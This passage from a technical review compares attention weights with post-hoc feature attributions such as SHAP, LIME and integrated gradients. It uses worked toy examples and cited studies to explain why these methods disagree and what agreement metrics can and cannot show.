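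The maps show where two methods differ but give little indication of how much. If every difference were a hundred times smaller, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the disagreement map would mark the same pixels. Two almost identical heatmaps can therefore produce a striking disagreement map. A pixel can also appear in both maps, for example if it scores 1.0 in one heatmap and 0.6 in the other, and each score is high for its heatmap. Kanamugire and Djoumessi report no overlap scores, so their results don't establish whether the coarse or the fine pair agrees more.

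### Chance agreement, near-ties and shared errors

Some agreement arises by chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. This may partly explain why feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were higher than the other metrics.

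Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected from chance and dividing by the most that could be gained over it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) applies it to the predictions of two models, but the same correction suits feature agreement. If two methods share four of their top five COMPAS features, the corrected score is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.3.$$

In a news text of 44 words, two random top-11 lists would share a quarter of their words on average. Correcting for this chance overlap lowers the feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input from 0.61 to about 0.48. After correction, agreement is stronger on the news texts than on COMPAS, where the uncorrected score is 0.80.

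Near-ties, by contrast, make explanations look more different than they are. In the patient example, BMI has a SHAP value of 0.02 and heart rate 0.01. A small estimation error could swap their ranks, which would lower the rank correlation with attention from 0.7 to 0.6. Swapping blood pressure and glucose, at 0.30 and −0.20, would lower it by the same amount but would take a much larger error.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often SHAP's ranking changes when the same estimator runs again on the same model and input. They ran it five times per case, each time with a different sample of 100 background cases to fill in absent features. For a transformer trained on a credit dataset with ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between two runs. But the numerical distance between the explanations almost never exceeded the threshold they had set using randomly generated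 scores. They consider this consistent with features of similar importance changing places, though they did not measure the gaps between feature scores within individual explanations.

On two smaller datasets, the same feature ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally. When attention and SHAP rank different features first, a developer should therefore run SHAP several times. If SHAP's top feature keeps changing, its disagreement with attention in any one run means little.

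High agreement can also be misleading. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with cluster averages, repeated runs gave much more similar explanations because they shared the same compressed background. But on the same credit dataset, 78 to 90 per cent of these explanations, depending on the model, had top-three lists that differed from the full-background lists by more than a random reference level.

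High overlap between heatmaps can be a warning sign. *CASE* (2025) uses one method to produce a heatmap for each of the model's two most likely classes, then measures feature agreement between the maps' top pixels. If the maps overlap heavily, the method may be highlighting the same region regardless of the class.

No agreement metric can detect an error that both methods make. Take the function

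$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$$

at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, which extends the earlier one-variable example. The gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, and gradient times input gives the same two numbers. Both methods name $x_2$ as the most important feature and agree perfectly on its sign and rank. Yet relative to a baseline of zero, $x_1$ raises the output by 1 and $x_2$ by only 0.1. Integrated gradients would give these correct values and would disagree with both.

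## Why attention weights and post-hoc scores differ

A low correlation between attention and SHAP shows that their rankings differ, but not why. In a classifier with one attention head and three input words, we can calculate every score by hand and trace each difference to its cause.

### Four explanations of a three-word text

The classifier takes the words *the*, *dreadful* and *fun* as input. Each word $t$ has an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and a score $s_t$, which the final layer computes from the word's value vector. The output is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, here $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.5$. A negative output means the classifier labels the review negative.

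| | *the* | *dreadful* | *fun* | Order by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −2 | +1 | |
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | the, dreadful, fun |
| Weight times score | 0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | dreadful, fun, the |
| Effect of the word, by single removal | +0.75 | −0.64 | +0.17 | the, dreadful, fun |
| Shapley value | +0.33 | −1.37 | +0.54 | dreadful, fun, the |

The word *the* ranks first by attention weight because it makes up 60 per cent of the weighted average. Its score is zero, so it ranks last when each word's weight is multiplied by its score. These products add up to the output.

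For single removal, we delete a word, rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again, and subtract the new output from the old one. Without *the*, the weights of *dreadful* and *fun* rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to −1.25. So *the* raises the output by 0.75, more than any other word changes it. It carries no sentiment, but it dilutes the other words, and most of what it dilutes is *dreadful*. The general formula is

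$$f - f_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(s_t - f),$$

where $f_{-t}$ is the output without word $t$. Under this rule, a word matters if its score is far from the output. Removing a word with a score of exactly −0.5 would change nothing, however large its weight.

The Shapley values apply the same removal rule to every subset of the words and set the output for an empty text to 0. *The* adds 0 when it comes first, +1.33 when it joins only *dreadful*, −0.86 when it joins only *fun*, and +0.75 when it comes last. These cases have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of *the* is 0.33. Its diluting effect partly cancels out because it weakens *fun* as well as *dreadful*. The other two words gain importance because a word on its own always has a weight of 1. The output would be −2 for *dreadful* alone and +1 for *fun* alone, even though *fun* has a weight of only 0.1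 in the full text.

If we leave the other weights unchanged when we remove a word, both single removal and Shapley values give exactly weight times score. The last three rows of the table therefore differ only because of the rule for removing a word. The attention row differs from them because it leaves out the scores.

### The formulas for a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues derived similar relations for their one-layer sentiment classifier. With a single head, its output is the formula above with $s_t = W v_t$. Their first theorem gives the gradient with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$:

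$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W^\top + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_k^\top q \right],$$

where the matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn embeddings into values and keys, and $q$ is the classification token's query. A change to the embedding affects the output in two ways. It changes the token's value vector, which gives the first term, and it changes how much attention the token receives, which gives the second. The second term contains $s_t - f$, the same difference that decides the effect of single removal.

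Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives gradient times input, which simplifies to $\alpha_t [s_t + z_t (s_t - f)]$, where $z_t = q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d_k}$ is the token's raw attention score before the softmax. Adding 1 to every raw score doesn't change the attention weights or the output, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it adds 0.3, −0.45 and 0.15 to the gradient times input of *the*, *dreadful* and *fun*. So two classifiers with the same attention weights, word scores and output can get different explanations.

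The second theorem concerns LIME, which replaces deleted words with a marker for an unknown word. For one head and a long input window, the coefficient of a word is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha^u_t s^u_t\bigr),$$

where $\alpha^u_t$ and $s^u_t$ are the attention weight and score of the marker at the same position. The factor 3/2 doesn't affect the ranking. If the marker has a score of zero, LIME ranks words by weight times score. If the marker resembles the word in weight and score, the coefficient is near zero even for a word that adds a lot to the output.

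| Explanation | Formula for one head |
|---|---|
| Attention | $\alpha_t$ |
| Weight times score | $\alpha_t s_t$ |
| Gradient times input | $\alpha_t\,[s_t + z_t(s_t - f)]$ |
| LIME | $\approx \tfrac{3}{2}(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha^u_t s^u_t)$ |
| Single removal with rescaled weights | $\alpha_t (s_t - f)/(1 - \alpha_t)$ |

Every post-hoc score's formula contains $\alpha_t$, so we can expect some correlation with attention. The two can still differ because attention does not account for the word's score, its distance from the output or the replacement for a deleted word.

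The LIME theorem assumes that no word in the text repeats and that padding fills most of the model's input window. Deleting one word then hardly changes the total in the softmax, so the dilution that put *the* first in our example doesn't appear in the formula. Lopardo and colleagues found that the formula also matched LIME closely on real reviews with repeated words. But their model has no skip connections or feed-forward layers, and they warn that approximation errors may build up over several layers. The theorems prove that attention omits these terms even in a very simple network, but they don't establish how large the resulting gap is in a model like BERT.

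A partial remedy is to measure the length of the weighted value vector, $\alpha_t \lVert v_t \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. A word with a large weight and a tiny value vector then no longer looks important. *Attention is not only a weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020, cited in Lopardo et al.) analyses transformers with vector norms. But length ignores direction. If the final layer is $W = (0, 1)$, a value vector of $(10, 0)$ is long and adds nothing to the output. The vectors $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$ have the same length but push the prediction in opposite directions, so the measure still doesn't show the sign of a word's contribution.

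### How mixing between words lowers the correlation

The three-word classifier scores each word separately. In most language models, the attention layer instead receives states that already combine information from several words. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how much this mixing matters in *Attention is not Explanation*, although their main aim was to test whether attention explains predictions.

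Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before the attention layer. For each input, they calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and two other rankings, one from gradients and one from leaving out one word at a time and measuring the change in the output. They repeated the gradient comparison with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own. The table shows average correlations for some of their datasets, using the first class where they list several.

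| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, separate words | Leaving out words, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Across the datasets, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler encoder. The attention mechanism was the same, so the encoder accounts for the difference. In a BiLSTM, the state at each position also contains information about neighbouring words.

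Part of the simpler encoder's higher correlation between attention and gradients comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so when the encoder processes each word separately, the result is roughly $\alpha_t |s_t|$, which contains the attention weight as a factor. Scores from leaving out words don't have this link, because the model recomputes its attention each time, but their correlation with attention was also about 0.375 higher with the simpler encoder. The comparison is most informative for classification, where the encoders were similarly accurate, because the simpler one did much worse on question answering.

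Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with absolute gradients and the size of the change in output, so the attention weights' lack of sign cannot explain these low correlations. Comparing attention weights with signed SHAP values would add another source of disagreement.

Each transformer layer mixes information between words again, which is why attention rollout traces weights back to the input. Averaging over heads introduces another error, because each head's weights sum to one, so a head that barely affects the output counts as much as an essential one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off individual heads. Michel and colleagues found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little to its performance. Voita and colleagues found that heads with high weights on adjacent words were among the least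 important, while heads that attended to rare words mattered more despite lower average weights.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted *waste* and the alternative weights highlighted *was*, but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting the highlighted words as responsible for the prediction is misleading.

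In our example, the weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5 also give an output of −0.5, and so do 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The word *the* can have any weight from 0 to 0.75 if the other two are adjusted, because the three weights have to meet only two conditions, that they sum to one and that they produce the right output. In a longer text, the weights can vary even more.

But changing the weights also changes the calculation. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, *dreadful* contributes −1 and *fun* contributes +0.5, instead of −0.6 and +0.1. The original weights can still correctly describe what the model did, even though the prediction did not depend on those particular weights, since others give the same result.

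Wiegreffe and Pinter made a related objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each input and inserted them into a trained model, which might never produce such weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. This is harder because one set of parameters has to work for the whole dataset. They also excluded datasets on which equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, since attention can explain little there.

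Text classification models can have different attention but make similar predictions. When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method for training such models to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, the training failed to produce different attention. This may be because these tasks often depend on a particular word or passage, so the model has less freedom in where it attends. The failure could also be due to a weakness in the training method.

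Wiegreffe and Pinter also took attention weights from trained models and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word separately. The original weights were generally more useful to this network than the adversarial ones, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This supports using attention to learn about a model across a dataset, but it doesn't establish that the highest weight marks the most important word in a single prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention only as one possible explanation.

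### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which ignored the mixing before the attention layer and checked only whether the weights rank that layer's own inputs correctly. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the rest of the model, as in our removal example. The models classified reviews by rating or questions by topic. Half of them summarised sentences and then attended to the summaries, while the others attended directly to the words.

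In sentence-based models trained on the four datasets, about 8 to 12 per cent of decisions changed when the sentence with the highest attention weight was removed but not when a random sentence was, and only 1 to 3 per cent showed the reverse. So the weights carry information about importance. But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither removal changed the decision, although these models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence may be spread over the text, so that any one of several sentences about sport is enough for the topic "sports". Kadem and Zheng describe the same difficulty for parts of a network. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both may have a large one.

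Because other items can support the same decision when one is removed, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information across words before the attention layer, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often improved the ranking slightly.

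The same happens with our three words. If we remove words in order of attention, we remove *the* first, which makes the output more negative, and the decision changes only once we remove *dreadful* too. The gradient with respect to each weight depends on the word's score and ranks *dreadful* first. Removing that word alone raises the output to +0.14, which changes the decision. Removing one word at a time also ranked *the* first, because it measured how much the output changed, not whether the decision did. A large change can make the existing decision more secure, as removing *the* does.

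### Agreement with another method as a test

Jain and Wallace correlate attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out words, and treat agreement as a sign that attention is correct. They acknowledge that neither measure is enough to interpret a network, but argue that each at least has a known meaning. The two measures correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, but this may be because attention measures something else rather than because it is incorrect.

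Neely and colleagues reject this kind of test. They argue, in Lopardo and colleagues' summary, that consistency between explanation methods should not count as a criterion unless a proper ground truth is available. In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, most post-hoc methods also disagreed with one another, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting nearly all of those methods too.

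The three-word example also supports the objection. Kendall's $\tau$ between attention and single removal is 1, since both rank the words in the same order, but between attention and the absolute Shapley values it is −1/3. For the same model, whose workings we know completely, a researcher who chose single removal as the reference would conclude that attention is perfect, and one who chose Shapley values would conclude that it is worse than chance.

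Even when we know the model completely, we must therefore define "important" before we can decide which word is the most important. If it means how much each word added to the sum, weight times score is the correct measure and attention alone is wrong. If it means what happens when the word is absent and the weights adjust, single removal is correct. A known answer allows a fair test only of methods that address the same question.

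### An attention model of pedestrian traffic

Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan met this problem in *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (August 2026), a study of pedestrian traffic around 100 railway stations in Tokyo. They divided the area around each station into eight rings, each 100 metres wide, and recorded the floor area of 15 types of building in every ring. A three-layer transformer treated the rings as tokens and predicted the number of walking trips.

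The ring closest to the station had the highest average attention, at 0.155. Yet it supplied only one of the 20 features with the largest SHAP values, the floor area of detached houses. The top feature by SHAP value was commercial floor area between 700 and 800 metres from the station. Nakayama and colleagues do not settle why attention and SHAP differ, but they consider SHAP the more reliable basis for interpretation. They use the SHAP results to question the assumption that development right next to a station generates the most pedestrian traffic.

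Several differences between the two calculations could produce this conflict:

- **Attention scores whole rings, and SHAP scores single features.** A ring with 15 moderately important features could matter more than one with a few features at the top of the list. Treating each ring as one player would give comparable scores. With eight rings there are only 256 subsets, few enough for exact Shapley values.
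- **The attention comes from the last layer.** By then, each position combines information from several rings.
- **The attention is nearly even.** Equal weights would give every ring 0.125. The lowest average was 0.113, so the ranking rests on modest differences.
- **SHAP compares each station with other stations.** A ring that affects the prediction equally everywhere gets small SHAP values, even if the model depends on it.

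The model is a weak basis for either ranking. Nakayama and colleagues trained it on 30 random splits of the data, each with 80 stations for training and 20 for testing. The average $R^2$ on the test stations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, was 0.152, with a standard deviation of 0.652. They explained only the model with the best test $R^2$, 0.835. One would want to know whether attention and SHAP rank the rings the same way across the other splits before drawing conclusions about urban planning. Nakayama and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

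### Where rollout and SHAP partly agree

In a July 2026 study of age prediction, Biccari and colleagues found a more favourable result for attention. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers on 72 blood and clinical measurements from about 16,000 people, and compared attention rollout with a gradient-based approximation to SHAP. The two methods shared on average 50 to 78 per cent of their top six features, depending on the number of layers, compared with about 8 per cent expected for two random lists.

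Over all 72 features, however, the rank correlation was close to zero, so the two rankings must be almost unrelated below the top features. Differences between training runs are unlikely to be the main reason, because rollout rankings from separately trained models correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.80, and SHAP rankings were even more stable.

Biccari and colleagues also prove a theorem that links rollout to SHAP, but they state that it does not explain the agreement. It splits the model into a linear part, $\beta^\top R x$, and a remainder $e(x)$, where $R$ is a rollout matrix that stays the same for every input. For independent features with mean zero, the average absolute Shapley value of feature $j$ satisfies

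$$I_j \le \beta^{+} c_j\, \mathbb{E}|X_j| + 2 \lVert e \rVert_\infty.$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's rollout score, $\beta^{+}$ is the largest absolute entry of $\beta$, and $\lVert e \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the remainder. If the remainder is small, a feature with a very low rollout score must have a low Shapley value, but a feature with a high rollout score may have any value up to the bound. Real blood measurements are also correlated, and the attention in a real transformer changes with the input.

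The linear part would predict more agreement than Biccari and colleagues observed. In their deeper models, the rows of the rollout matrix were almost identical, so the coefficient of each feature in $\beta^\top R x$ is nearly proportional to its rollout score, unless the entries of $\beta$ cancel out. Rollout and SHAP should therefore rank all the features similarly, apart from differences in how much the features vary. The near-zero correlation suggests that the remainder, which includes everything rollout leaves out, is large. This leaves the overlap among the top six features unexplained, and the overlap may not carry over to other data.

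### Whether SHAP can settle the matter

SHAP describes the model's output, and it did better than plain attention in Eggen and colleagues' tests on BERT. Thorne and colleagues, cited by Lopardo and colleagues, had similar results with other post-hoc methods. They made new predictions using only the features each method selected, and the predictions were more accurate with features from LIME and a related tool than with features from attention.

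Nakayama and colleagues say they prefer SHAP because it is based on axioms from game theory. The axioms determine how to divide the payoff for a given value function, but not which value function to use. In the three-word example, the Shapley value of *the* is +0.33 if the other weights adjust and 0 if they stay fixed. Both sets of values satisfy the axioms. The output for an empty text must also be chosen, because attention weights cannot sum to one when there are no words. Setting it to +0.3 instead of 0 would lower every Shapley value by 0.1.

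SHAP can therefore be evidence against a specific claim about the output, if its removal rule fits the claim. Suppose someone concludes from the attention weights that *the* made the review negative. The word's Shapley value is not negative in either version, and its score is zero, both of which contradict the claim. But if the claim is only that *the* received the largest share of the attention, a low SHAP value has no bearing on it.

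## Why post-hoc methods differ from one another

SHAP gave the word *the* a different value under each removal rule, although the model stayed the same. Post-hoc methods differ for similar reasons. Each method compares the prediction with something else, and because these comparisons differ, two methods can highlight different features even when both are calculated correctly.

### One function, three rankings

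Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$$

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 1.7 at the input and 0 at the baseline. One can score the features by removing each from the full input, by adding each to the baseline, or by averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do:

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
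| Remove one feature from the full input | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removal ranks $x_3$ last, while adding each feature alone and the Shapley calculation both rank it first. The rankings differ because the product $x_1 x_2$ depends on both features being present. Removing either one eliminates the whole product, so removal counts it twice. Adding either one alone contributes nothing, and the Shapley calculation splits the product equally between the two.

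*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) calls these full, partial and pure effects. It proves that, if the rule for absent features stays fixed, the three differ only because of interactions, the parts of the output that appear only when several features are present together. The only interaction here has size 1. The full effect gives each of its two features all of it, the partial effect gives each half, and the pure effect gives them none. All three agree on $x_3$ because it takes part in no interaction.

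Gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.7, the same as removal, while integrated gradients match the Shapley values. LIME's ranking can agree with either, depending on its settings. If LIME keeps each feature with probability $p$ and gives all samples equal weight, its coefficients are $p$, $p$ and 0.7, so $x_3$ ranks first when $p$ is below 0.7 and last when $p$ is above it.

### A copied feature

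Now add a feature $x_4$ that the model ignores but that always has the same value as $x_3$ in the data. Suppose that each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability and that the features are otherwise unrelated. SHAP then depends on how it fills in absent features. Marginal SHAP draws their values from the data without regard to the features that are present. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that match the present features:

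$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the results are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the conditional version, knowing that $x_4$ is 1 also means knowing that $x_3$ is 1. Whichever of the two comes first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so $x_3$ falls from first place to joint last.

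Suppose $x_4$ is an applicant's sex and $x_3$ is an occupation code that happens to match it. To find out whether the lender's model uses sex, an auditor needs the marginal value, which is zero. The conditional value is more useful for finding out whether sex predicts the model's decisions.

A drawback of the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = -1$. This is harmless here because the model ignores $x_4$, but a network that uses both features could behave erratically on such inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost all uses, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation, whereas Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management. TreeSHAP offers a version of each, and the two give different attributions when features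 are correlated. Two analysts can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction, so Sarpong and Commey want every paper to name the version it used.

Neither version of SHAP shows whether a feature is related to the predicted outcome. Suppose a model predicts a disease from two columns, one containing a blood reading with some instrument error and the other containing only that error. A good model subtracts the error from the reading, so it relies on a column that has no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that assign importance to such features. These scores describe the model correctly but would mislead a researcher looking for signs of the disease.

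### Baselines and replacement values

In the three-feature model, moving the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) changes the Shapley values from 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 to 0, 1 and 0.7. The new baseline already contains $x_1$, so adding $x_2$ is enough to complete the product, and $x_2$ moves from joint last to first. In images, integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises an object by a black spot.

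A replacement can also add evidence of its own. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied this with a network that outlines floods in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. A patch counts as important if replacing it lowers that probability. They compared five replacements:

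| Replacement | What the maps marked as important |
|---|---|
| Lowest pixel value in the channel | mostly the background |
| Mean of the background pixels | water or background, depending on the scene |
| A constant drawn from nearby pixel values | broadly as for the background mean |
| A patch from another image | broadly as for the background mean |
| The same pixels in random order | mainly boundaries between water and land |

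In images with wide rivers and a lot of water, two ways of replacing pixels gave opposite signs. Replacing them with the background mean gave water a positive contribution to the prediction and the background a negative one, while shuffling them reversed the signs. Putting background values into a patch of river removes the evidence for water there, but shuffling the patch keeps its dark pixel values and changes only their arrangement. The two maps therefore measure the network's response to different changes.

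Replacing part of the land with the lowest pixel value creates a false pool, because water looks dark in radar images. Schlegel and Hänsch tested the maps made with this replacement by deleting the top-ranked regions first. The network's outline of the water stayed fairly accurate until late in the test, which suggests that the maps had missed the regions the network relied on.

The deletion test also needed something to put in place of the deleted regions. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network mistook it for water wherever they put it. They then replaced water with the mean of the background and background with the mean of the water. In the wide-river images, deleting regions in the order given by the background-mean map quickly ruined the outline, while the shuffled map's order took much longer. This favours the background-mean map, but the test used almost the same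 replacement as the map. The similarity didn't guarantee a good result, since the background-mean maps did poorly in three of the five groups of images. The study used only 44 test images across the five groups, so it gives stronger evidence that the choice of replacement matters than that any one replacement is best.

### Feature size, output scale and sampling error

Merging features can remove a disagreement. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one feature, removal, addition and the Shapley value all give the pair a score of 1 and $x_3$ a score of 0.7, because the interaction now lies inside a single feature. Summing the features' separate scores does not always give the same result as merging them. For the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 2/3, but the pair gets 1/2 when treated as one feature. A developer who sums the SHAP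 values of the features in a hospital visit may therefore get a different number from one who treats the visit as a single feature.

Schlegel and Hänsch varied the size of their patches from 8 to 128 pixels across. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score mixes the effects of water and land. A superpixel that follows the river can give the same stretch of water a different score. Larger patches also tended to have larger scores because they changed more of the image.

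The ranking of features can also depend on whether a tool explains a probability or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose three features add +3.5, +1.5 and −2 to the log-odds, for a total of 3, or a probability of 95 per cent. By size, the −2 feature ranks above the +1.5 feature. On the probability scale, the order reverses. Removing the +1.5 feature lowers the probability to 82 per cent, while removing the −2 feature raises it only to 99 per cent, because the probability is already close to its limit.

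*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* adds up the Shapley values for each of a patient's signals instead of averaging them, which keeps the totals on the scale of the model's output. With more than two classes, methods can also differ because a feature that only lowers another class's score raises the predicted class's probability without changing the predicted class's score. SHAP on probabilities can therefore highlight a region that Grad-CAM on the class score leaves blank.

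Sampling error is the only cause described so far that more computation can remove. When SHAP samples random orders of the features, using four times as many orders halves the typical error. Once repeated runs give the same ranking, more sampling will not resolve disagreements between marginal and conditional SHAP, or between attributions computed with a grey baseline and a black one.

### Different models with the same predictions

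Two explanations can also differ because they describe different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP values on cases where all five predicted the same class. Of 93,510 pairs of explanations, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost, one of the tree ensembles, but age in the logistic regression.

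Both explanations can be faithful. Trees can represent an interaction such as $x_1 x_2$ and a logistic regression without product terms cannot, so the two models compute different functions even when they assign the same class. In the more extreme case of the copied feature, a second model that uses $0.7\,x_4$ in place of $0.7\,x_3$ would make exactly the same prediction for every case in the data. Marginal SHAP would credit $x_3$ in one model and $x_4$ in the other, and both attributions would be faithful. Conditional SHAP would give 0.35 to each feature in both models, which is more stable but does not show which feature the model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that this trade-off is general, and that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others.

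Thackshanaramana's "equal predictions" are only loosely equal, because two models count as agreeing if they choose the same class, even if one gives it a probability of 55 per cent and the other 95. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79 per cent compared with about 82 for the trees. The comparison used exact TreeSHAP values for the trees but KernelSHAP estimates for the logistic regression. However, those estimates varied far less between runs than the explanations varied between models, so sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the models' explanations.

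In a further test on identical training data, Thackshanaramana compared pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds. Their explanations had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the whole gap to the type of model. But a perfect correlation suggests that changing the seed produced the same XGBoost model again, so the test reveals little about models whose training involves chance. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar figure, 0.52, for the attribution maps of heart-trace networks trained on the same data and task with different seeds.

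A developer can rule out this cause by running both tools on the same saved model.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a single exact explanation of a model supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

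The theorem assumes that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about.

A single feature shows how the argument works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

- **Model A** is $f(x) = x$.
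- **Model B** rises with a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of −2, so that it is back at 1 when $x = 1$.

Models A and B both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. If a rule that guesses the direction from the score is right about A with probability $q$, it is right about B with probability $1 - q$. Its average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The argument extends to many features because, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature from its own function alone.

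The SHAP value for a loan applicant's income is measured against a baseline that may be far from her actual income, so a positive value does not establish that earning slightly more would help her.

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models. If a particular trained network's output rises steadily with income, the SHAP value would suggest the right direction. The attribution is also still correct as a comparison with the baseline, since $x$ raised the output by 1 in both models. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. They are +1 for model A and −2 for model B, which shows how each output responds to a small change in $x$. Running the model again with a slightly higher $x$ also shows this, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries once the user has defined the question.

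The theorem limits what people can infer from an attribution, whether or not a second method agrees with it. Sarpong and Commey misread it when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet its conditions, yet they agree perfectly on models A and B.

### Checking a conflict between SHAP and Grad-CAM

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy is more useful for diagnosing disagreements, which it traces to five choices: the value function, the reference or baseline, the path along which a method integrates gradients, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule, which governs how a method passes relevance back through the layers. They also propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such assumptions.

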